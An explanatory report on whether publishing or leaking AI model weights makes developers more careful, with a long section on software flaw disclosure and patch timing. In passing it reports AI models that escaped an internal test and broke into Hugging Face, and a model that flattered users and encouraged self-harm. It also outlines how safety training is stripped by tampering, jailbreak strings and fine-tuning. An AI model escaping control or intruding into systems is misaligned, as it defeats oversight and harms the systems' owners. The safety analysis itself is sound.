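# Does the Release or Leak of Model Weights Change Developers' Safety Practices?

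## What are model weights, and what counts as a change in safety practice?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model, called a hosted model, only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Someone with access to a model's weights can also leak them, or an intruder can steal them.

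Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how the release or leak of model weights affects developers' safety practices. Some argue that a developer that cannot take its model back has a strong reason to build better safeguards, just as publishing software flaws is supposed to have pushed companies to fix them. Others argue that exposure mainly spreads dangerous abilities and gives developers less reason to pay for safeguards that anyone can remove. Testing either view requires establishing what a developer loses when others hold the weights and what would count as a change in its safety practices.

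### What a holder of the weights can do

A set of weights is an ordinary computer file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open-weight models released in August 2025 consists of 116.8 billion numbers. The file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Producing those numbers took 2.1 million hours of processor time. The weights of the largest hosted models take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation.

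Running a model costs very little compared with training it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who obtains the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run the model. An engineer may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

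Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can record it, block it or close the account that sent it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), but this training also runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can screen the examples. None of these controls apply to someone who has the weights, who can run the model offline, fine-tune it on anything, study its internal computations and share original or altered copies.

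Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case where this made a practical difference. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's staff wanted to use an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models they tried first blocked the requests, because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no attacker data left the company. The absence of filters would be just as useful to an attacker, and Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder had used a hosted or an open-weight model.

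"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most publicly released models come without their training data and training code. Outsiders can probe and alter such a model, but they cannot look up what its developer removed from the training data.

### Why publication is final

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had downloaded the weights and reuploaded them elsewhere before the deletion, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

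A developer can restore an earlier version of a hosted model, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. When OpenAI postponed that model's release to allow more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave one reason in a post quoted by Gizmodo: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

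Taking down the download page still puts off casual users, and the developer can try to make the old model obsolete by offering a safer one. But a correction reaches only those who choose to install it, and people who want the old model for its flaws will not install it.

### Release, leak, theft and distillation

Weights leave a developer's control in three ways. In a release, the developer chooses to publish them. In a leak, someone with access publishes them without permission. In a theft, an intruder or insider takes them and may keep them secret. RAND counted one known leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The best-known leak is that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Thefts are harder to count because a careful thief leaves no public trace. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

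These differences affect what one can learn from each event. A developer that plans a release can prepare the model for it, so it decides on precautions and publication together. A leak or theft is closer to an accident, and may happen to a developer that had made no preparations and whose model's safeguards all depended on the weights staying private.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account illustrates the mechanism. The copying ran through Anthropic's own service, so the company could look for patterns in the traffic and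 tighten its checks on new accounts, which no developer can do once a stranger has the weights. Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the theft of weights from the loss of training methods, which spread through code, documents and conversation. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine what its engineers remember in the same way.

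### Which safeguards travel with the weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups safeguards for open-weight models into those inside the model, those around it, and those in the developer's procedures.

Developers of hosted models use input and output filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. They also monitor accounts for misuse, ban offenders and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of these measures depend on the developer running the service. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute considers this useful against accidental harm and unskilled abusers, but anyone who has the weights can leave the filter off.

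Two safeguards are built into the weights, so every copy starts with them. Data filtering removes harmful material, such as texts on dangerous pathogens, before training so that the model never learns it. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it may leave the underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI used both for its gpt-oss models. A determined person who has the weights can attack either safeguard by tampering, which means changing the weights after release, but the two are not equally resistant.

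Counting safeguards can therefore be misleading, because a developer that moves from hosting a model to publishing its weights loses its filters and monitoring however careful it is. A more careful developer would do more safety work on the model itself, or decide not to publish it.

### The practices that exposure might change

Safety practice is what a developer regularly does to limit harm. Seven practices matter here, and each leaves different traces.

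| Practice | What the developer does | Possible sign of more care |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes harmful material before training | Filters cover more subjects |
| Testing before release | Measures what the finished model can do and what it refuses | A release waits for a test result |
| Tampering evaluation | Alters the model as an attacker would, then tests it | Release documents give results for an altered version |
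| Staged release | Lets a small group use the model first, then widens access | A trial period comes before publication |
| Weight security | Limits who can reach and copy private weights | Fewer employees can read the full weights |
| Public reporting | Publishes test results, safeguards and incidents | The developer reports what it used to keep to itself |
| Decision to release | Chooses whether to publish the weights | The developer holds back a model that failed a test |

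Tampering evaluation is the practice most specific to exposed weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually estimated the dangers of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. That method tests the published version and gives little information about what an attacker could turn it into. Before the release of gpt-oss, these OpenAI researchers therefore trained the model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

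Such a comparison estimates marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging each release this way can understate the total risk, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker, but it also observed that guarding copies of a model is pointless once the model is public. If a leak leads a developer to guard its weights better, the improvement will protect its next model rather than the leaked one.

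The last practice in the table is hard to score. Keeping weights private preserves the filters and the option to withdraw the model, but it also prevents independent researchers from examining the weights for faults. A developer that stops publishing weights after a leak has changed its practice, but whether it has become safer depends on which effect matters more in that case.

### Whose practice changes

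Exposure can affect the developer whose weights are out, its rivals, and the companies and individuals who build products on the exposed model. Rivals may learn from the event, fear that the same will happen to them, or feel pressed to release sooner because a capable model is now available for free. Those who build on the model take over some of the developer's responsibilities, and OpenAI warns them in its model card that they may have to add safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products.

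Builders who adapt a model can sometimes design better safeguards for their users than the original developer could. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a company that turns a general model into an online therapy chatbot. Such a company knows which mental health content is dangerous to its users and can write filters for it. But builders are not obliged to add safeguards, and some use their freedom to modify the model to remove existing ones.

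The three parties can change their safety practices in opposite directions. A leak might make one developer more careful and its rivals more hurried, so evidence about that developer alone does not establish the overall effect.

### What would show that exposure was the cause

Suppose a developer runs two safety tests on each model before a leak and six afterwards. The rise of four is a start, but the leak may not explain all of it. A comparison with a similar developer that had no leak helps. If that company went from two tests to five over the same period, something other than the leak was probably pushing the whole industry, and the estimate for the leak shrinks:

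effect of the leak = (6 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 1

The calculation assumes that both companies would have changed at the same pace without the leak, and that the leak did not affect the comparison company. The second assumption is weak in AI because the few leading developers watch each other closely. If the comparison company added tests because of the leak, the subtraction removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

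A change in safety practice that follows a release or leak may have other causes, which need to be checked separately. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer whose weights leaked early that year would probably have looked more careful by December even without the leak. New laws, customer demands and growing capabilities can also make developers more careful. Deliberate releases pose a further problem because developers choose which models to publish. If they publish only those they consider harmless, open-weight models will look safer even if publication improved nothing.

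Clean comparisons are seldom possible because there are so few developers and so few leaks. The next best evidence is a record that ties a specific change to a specific exposure, such as a dated document citing the leak as the reason for a new rule. A developer's later explanation of its own motives is weaker evidence because the developer benefits from appearing responsible.

A new written policy may not change what a developer does, and a change in what the developer does may not reduce harm. For example, Microsoft already required a toxicity test when its researchers published WizardLM 2 without one. Developers may also take safety measures they don't document. Casper and colleagues note that the documents released with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered, so a missing detail is poor evidence that a developer did nothing.

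Suppose a company called Alder has its weights leaked in March. In June it publishes a policy that requires a tampering evaluation before every release. Over the next year it releases four models and runs the evaluation on only one of them, the same as in the year before the leak. Meanwhile, reports of fraud committed with Alder's models fall by half because the fraudsters have switched to a cheaper model from another company. Alder has changed its written policy but not its practice, and neither explains the fall in reports. If Birch, a competitor with no leak, adopted the same policy in the same month because a large customer had demanded it of both companies, then the leak doesn't explain Alder's new policy either.

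## Why might exposure make a developer more careful?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter that much of the technology industry signed in July 2026, presents the optimistic view. It argues that researchers who can examine a model will find its weaknesses, develop safeguards and improve them over time. It cites open-source software, whose code anyone can read, as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. It also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

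Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, and reads it as an attempt to head off US restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the campaign to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The letter also followed news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test.

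Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that free models make more useful. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides now dominates the discussion. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly hosted models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

The letter is mainly about what outsiders can do for a model. Whether the developer also becomes more careful depends on how outside work, or the fear of it, would affect the people who build and release the model.

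### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July, he opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected the claims that they "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open-weight or hosted, before release, and he wants judgments about whether open-weight models are riskier to be based on the results.

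Amodei, not the signatories, used the word "necessarily." The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Someone can believe that open weights often help people develop safeguards and still deny that they always do.

Testing before release would settle only part of the disagreement, because it can show whether a model's safeguards survive tampering but not whether outsiders will find new faults a year later or whether the developer will fix them. Amodei has a commercial interest as well. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

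### Where the argument comes from

The argument began in software security. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security specialist Bruce Schneier defended full disclosure, the practice of publishing a software flaw at once, even if no fix exists. He argued that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security, in airports and counterterrorism as well as in software.

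In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research group fast.ai, argued for releasing it. In security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, later justified this more fully. It argued that some safety research requires access to the model itself, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also thought secrecy was futile, because the GPT-3 paper had already shown well-funded organisations how to build such a model. But it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what such a model might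 be able to do.

Schneier and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, along with Yann LeCun of Meta and more than 1,800 others. The signatories said that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave another reason in a 2024 essay on open-source AI, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. He wrote that where AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". His argument could hold even if no developer became more careful.

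These and later statements give at least five reasons to expect developers to take more care, and each could be right or wrong regardless of the others.

### Outsiders find faults

Researchers who have a model's weights can observe and change its internal activity, while users of a hosted model see only its answers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes models, credits such access with revealing how shallow refusal training is. Researchers used automated searches to find strings of text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also found that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which someone with the weights can remove, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

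Thinking Machines does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard for open-weight models. Before publishing its Inkling models, it trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions too. The company's account suggests that research on other developers' weights influenced its tests, which is the kind of effect one would expect from the July letter.

For this to happen regularly, outsiders need enough information to find faults, a safe way to report them and a developer that will act. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that a standard definition of open-source AI requires. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further and objects that people cannot scrutinise AI models the way they scrutinise open-source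 software.

Reporting flaws can also be risky. Schneier recalls software companies threatening researchers with legal action for disclosing them. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* addresses this risk by setting out when the company will treat outside security research as authorised.

Even a well-reported finding may not change what the developer does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge that the benefits of scrutiny are "not automatic" and depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on findings. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the policy organisation Concordia AI. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, because developers differ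 in whether and how they use it.

A finding may also take time to affect developers' tests. Researchers showed in 2023 that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues introduced a method of testing deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss. They hoped it would help estimate the harm from future open-weight releases.

Developers that have released no weights may also learn from findings on open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of hosted models frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open-weight models, while safeguards for open-weight models remain immature.

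If scrutiny makes developers more careful, a fault that outsiders report in one model should be rarer in the same developer's next model. If the same fault kept appearing in model after model despite public reports, that would count against the idea. Equally fast improvement in hosted models would also count against it, because outsiders test those models without having the weights, as they did when they found that GPT-4o flattered its users.

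### Publicity makes neglect expensive

Schneier suggests that publication might make a developer act on findings it would prefer to ignore. A flaw in a company's software mostly harms its users, so the company has little to gain from paying for a fix. He says that a smart company treats flaws mainly as a public relations problem, and that publication makes that problem worse.

Schneier writes that companies at first ignored private reports of flaws. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". They began fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. Researchers later took up coordinated disclosure, which gives the company time to prepare a fix, but Schneier thinks this works only because the threat of publication remains. He gives no figures on how quickly companies issued fixes before and after the change.

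An AI developer will feel the same pressure only if people blame it for the harm and the blame hurts it. Blame is harder to assign when someone else has altered the model. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility as an open question when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The developer can blame whoever removed the safeguards, an excuse that a software company lacks when the flaw is in its own code.

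Governments can make neglect riskier for developers by threatening restrictions. The Trump administration considered action against open-weight models in the summer of 2026, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Such a threat gives developers a reason to show that they test their models, but also a reason to lobby, as the July letter illustrates.

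If bad publicity makes developers more careful, they should change their practices soon after it, especially the practices that critics attacked. If they issue statements and lobby but keep their tests the same, publicity has changed only what they say. If they fix faults just as readily when nobody outside the company knows about them, that would suggest that publicity isn't the reason for the fixes.

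### Protection has to be inside the model

A developer that publishes weights gives up its filters and monitoring, so it has to do any lasting safety work before release. It also gets only one attempt with each model, which is a reason to test more thoroughly.

Tse and colleagues give developers different advice for open-weight models. An earlier framework, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, manages models of intermediate risk through identity checks on users, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment. Releasing the weights removes all of these controls, so their framework for open-weight models shifts effort towards the training data and advises developers to treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level than they would in a hosted model.

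Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says that Anthropic published a report in September arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but its criticism shows that a more careful process does not guarantee that others will consider a model safe to publish.

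For the incentive to have much effect, developers need safeguards that survive tampering. Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report successes in reducing models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but also note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information through a search tool. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have done worse. Tse and colleagues cite cases where fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

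Amodei mentions another method that might help. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tried giving a model a separate, removable compartment for each kind of knowledge that could be used for good or harm. During training, only the relevant compartment learns from material containing that knowledge. A developer could then leave the compartment out of the weights it publishes. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

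Anthropic has worked on the method even though it keeps its weights private, so a developer can have reasons other than publication to build protection into a model. Comparing the models that a company publishes with those it only hosts would help show whether publication causes the extra effort. If it does, the company should filter data more strictly and run more tampering evaluations for the models it publishes. Equal effort on both kinds would suggest another cause, and a developer that published a capable model with refusal training alone would be a counterexample. For exposure to make a developer more careful, the developer must also care about what happens after release and be able to accept a delay when a rival is about to release a similar model.

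### Safety tools become cheaper

Open weights can make safety precautions less work because developers can use tools that other organisations have released. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written safety policy. Other developers can use it instead of training their own filter.

Suppose a filter costs $1 million to build from scratch but $50,000 to adapt from a free model. A small developer that expects a filter to save it $200,000 in complaints and lost customers would add one only if it could adapt the free model. Its users would then gain a safeguard, even though the developer is no more conscientious than before.

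Companies are trying to share such work more widely. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, published three days after the July letter, announced a group that will develop open security tools, and called for public investment in shared datasets, evaluation methods and attack simulators. Existing tools include Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face that prevents a file of weights from running hidden code when someone opens it. This protects people who download models but doesn't stop them from misusing those models.

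Developers also have to use the tools in addition to their existing safeguards. A developer that cancels its own tests because a free filter is available may end up less careful than before. It would be evidence against this pathway if many people downloaded a tool but few developers included it in their products, or if developers did less safety work of their own after the tool appeared. Sharing tools does not always require exposure, since a company can publish a filter while keeping its main model private.

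### A leak reveals weak security

The signatories of the July letter point out that hosted models "can be breached" too. If weights that a developer meant to keep private leak, the developer learns that its security failed. It can then find out how the weights got out, reduce the number of people who can copy them, and watch for unusual transfers. These measures do not make its next model less likely to help with harmful requests.

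A leak could have a wider effect if the developer concluded that any of its private weights might get out one day. Even for models it planned only to host, it would then have reason to filter training data and test altered versions, as a careful open-weight developer does.

A developer can learn from a leak only if it notices the loss, so it may learn nothing from a successful secret theft. It must also still have something to protect. A developer that decides to publish its next model has less reason to guard the weights, whatever the leak revealed. A second leak by the same route would be the clearest sign that a developer had learned little. Tighter access rules after a leak are harder to interpret, because a developer may also adopt them when its models become more valuable or when it begins to worry about spies.

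## Does publishing software flaws make vendors fix them faster?

Schneier describes companies that fixed flaws only after researchers published the details, but he gives no figures. Others have measured how long vendors (the companies and projects that produce software) take to release patches, the changes that remove flaws. The most careful study found that publication led vendors to release patches about a month sooner in the early 2000s. Later evidence is weaker, mostly because it tracks vendors working under a deadline without comparing them to a similar group that had none.

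### How the disclosure rules developed

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw often reported it to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT told the vendors first, then announced the flaw and where to get the patches, without explaining how the flaw worked.

Some subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list for open discussion of flaws, wanted more detail than CERT's notices gave. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that the notices often left him wondering what the bug was. He was answering a message whose writer called the notices useless to anyone running an unlisted version, because those people could not tell whether they were at risk.

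Vixie (1994) defended CERT on the list within hours. He thought it was useful for vendors to hear about a flaw before everyone else. But in the typical case he described, attackers were already using the flaw by the time CERT heard about it, and some vendors ignored CERT's warning.

Supporters of full disclosure based their case on both problems. USENIX (1999), a computing association, summarised their view that whoever finds a flaw is probably not the only one who has, so users are better off knowing about it, even without a patch, than being exposed unknowingly. According to CSO Magazine (2005), students, consultants and journalists emailed companies about flaws and got no answer.

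The two camps moved closer together. By February 1999 Bugtraq's moderator was advising people to give the vendor a week or two to respond, and to post the flaw if it didn't (Aleph One, 1999, *Administrivia*). *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted on Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October CERT would publish flaws 45 days after they were first reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. CERT could publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the policy might end a dispute of more than a decade, although CERT still refused to publish code that exploited a flaw.

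CERT has kept the 45-day deadline ever since. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organisations already find the deadline hard to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a patch, because people who find flaws would then publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

### Why publication might change the date of a patch

The economists Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, treat the date of a patch as a business decision. The vendor chooses the number of days, t, between learning of the flaw and releasing the patch, so as to minimise

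C(t) + λL(t)

C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day t, which falls as t grows because hurried work costs more. L(t) is customers' losses from attacks before the patch arrives, which rise with t. λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears itself, for example through lost sales or a damaged reputation. A vendor with a λ of zero would have no reason to hurry.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how publication enters the calculation. Let C = 900/t and L = ℓt, where ℓ is the customers' loss per day, and let the vendor bear a quarter of the loss, so λ = 0.25. The vendor should keep working at the slower, cheaper pace until the saving from one more day equals its share of one more day's losses:

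900/t² = 0.25ℓ, so t = 60/√ℓ

While the flaw is secret, few attackers know of it and ℓ = 1, so the best t is 60 days. If disclosure brings in more attackers and raises ℓ to 4, the best t falls to 30 days.

In this example, publishing the flaw at once cuts the time to a patch from 60 days to 30 but raises customers' losses from 60 × 1 = 60 to 30 × 4 = 120. A law that made the vendor bear the whole loss (λ = 1) would also produce a patch in 30 days, but customers would lose only 30 because the flaw would still be secret.

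A deadline can have much the same effect without a law. Suppose customers lose 1 unit a day until publication and 4 units a day afterwards, and the vendor knows the publication date in advance.

| Publication date | Day the vendor releases the patch | Customers' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 60 |
| Day 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Day 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Day 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Day 15 | 30 | 75 |
| At once | 30 | 120 |

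With a 45-day deadline, the vendor finishes the patch on day 45 because each further day of delay would cost it more than it saved. The threat of publication speeds up the patch, and nobody has to publish an unpatched flaw. A 90-day deadline changes nothing because the vendor would have finished by then anyway. A 15-day deadline is too expensive to meet, so the vendor misses it and customers spend 15 days with a public flaw and no patch.

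Real vendors do not know these curves so exactly, and how much publication increases attacks has to be measured separately. But the example shows why people who agree that deadlines work can still disagree about how long they should be.

### Measuring the effect

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. A flaw can affect several vendors' products, so the data contained 1,429 vendor-flaw pairs.

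They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a patch appears on a given day if none has appeared yet. Disclosure was a time-varying factor, so a flaw that became public on day 20 counted as secret until then and as public afterward. They could therefore compare the chance of a patch before and after publication, and across flaws.

Disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Under instant disclosure, where the public learns of a flaw as soon as the vendor does, patches came 35 days earlier.

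A simple comparison of averages could have given the opposite answer. Suppose vendors patch severe flaws in 20 days if they are secret and 15 if they are public, and minor flaws in 100 days if they are secret and 80 if they are public. Publication speeds up patches for both kinds. But people who find severe flaws may be more likely to keep them secret. If 90 of every 100 secret flaws are severe, and only 10 of every 100 public ones, the average is 28 days for secret flaws and 73.5 days for public ones, so publication would appear to slow vendors down.

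Timing can mislead in the same direction. If a vendor takes six months to patch a flaw, someone has far longer to publish it before the patch than if the vendor takes a week. Slowly patched flaws are therefore overrepresented among those published before a patch, even if publication has no effect on patching speed. Counting each flaw as unpublished until its publication date removes this distortion.

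The hazard model can't remove every bias, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. If people publish when a vendor has stopped answering emails, disclosure looks less effective than it is because those vendors are slow anyway, whereas publishing when a vendor has already promised a patch for next week makes it look more effective. The 1,429 pairs also carry less information than 1,429 unrelated flaws would, since vendors that share a flaw may coordinate their patches.

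Researchers have seldom been able to repeat the study, partly because dates are missing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier framework for timing each stage of a flaw's life. The framework's developers observed that vendors and coordinators rarely publish the dates it needs.

Disclosure habits have also changed. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), vendors released a fix before disclosing the flaw in 242 cases (about 78%), on average 17 days earlier. They disclosed first in only seven cases. When vendors usually fix flaws before the public learns of them, few recent cases are left for estimating the effect of early publication.

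### A reanalysis with a poor fit

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, analysed data the four economists had made available in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016). He describes the data as covering 2001 to 2003. His first chart showed that public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. He suspected that people kept the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors dealt with those first, as in the example above.

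Jones then fitted a hazard model that accounted for severity and concluded that patches took about 35% longer on average when only the vendor knew of the flaw. The difference was around 90% for low-severity flaws and 13% for high-severity ones. A plausible reason is that vendors already hurry to fix severe flaws, even without publicity.

These percentages are shaky. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's fit was 0.148, which Jones called very poor. A later version had a fit of 0.231, and its estimate of the average difference was nearly twice as large, at 63%. Jones also did not calculate margins of error for the percentages.

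The direction of the result is also in doubt. Jones writes that his disclosure variable equals 1 for private flaws, and its average effect in the model is positive. In a hazard model, a positive effect means that patches arrive sooner, so his printed output implies that vendors patched private flaws faster, which is the opposite of his conclusion. The output is consistent with his conclusion only if he described the variable backwards.

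His coefficients also imply that, for a flaw of average severity, the effect was large in 2001, much smaller in 2002, and in the opposite direction in 2003. The 35% figure averages over all three years. Jones's post is good evidence that raw averages mislead and that the effect of disclosure varies, but it is too uncertain to serve as a second estimate alongside the one from Arora and colleagues.

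### Investors and lawmakers

Publication works as the economists' model describes only if the vendor bears some of its customers' losses. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, did not take this for granted, because software licences usually limit the vendor's liability, and customers and courts expect complex software to have some defects.

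They therefore looked at share prices. They collected about 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed vendors over more than five years, and compared each vendor's share price on the day of the announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on average, and a further 0.8% if no patch was ready when the flaw was announced. Severe flaws cost them more than mild ones.

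The additional loss without a patch is the most relevant finding, because it gives a vendor a financial reason to have a patch ready before the flaw becomes public. Whether the vendor or an outsider found the flaw made no significant difference, which suggests that investors reacted to the flaw itself rather than to the embarrassment of an outside discovery.

Telang and Wattal put the average loss at $0.86 billion per announcement. At 0.6%, that implies vendors worth well over $100 billion on average, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to losses at small companies. The announcements came from leading newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, and a flaw that no newspaper covers would probably cost a vendor less. The study also didn't measure how vendors responded, and a vendor could accept a small fall in its share price and patch no faster.

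Lawmakers can increase the vendor's share of the loss more directly. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found that vendors released patches faster when they faced legislative pressure. Vendors also prioritized flaws that let an attacker read or alter data over flaws that only made a system unavailable. The study combined data from a US government database of flaws, government alerts and vendors' websites.

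This matches the prediction for a higher λ. Publication is only one way to make vendors patch faster, which complicates any study of disclosure over time. If a new law and a new disclosure rule arrive in the same few years, either could cause a fall in patch times.

### Google's 90-day deadline

The longest public record of vendors working under a fixed deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, including software from Google's competitors. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish flaws for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. In 2015, it added an optional 14-day extension for fixes that were nearly ready.

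By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. Publishing those 95 gave vendors reason to believe the threat of publication. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's responses to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor began releasing security updates twice as often.

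Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. His yearly figures start at 67 days in 2019, and most of the drop after that came in a single year. Vendors missed only one deadline in 2021, down from an average of nine a year over the previous two years.

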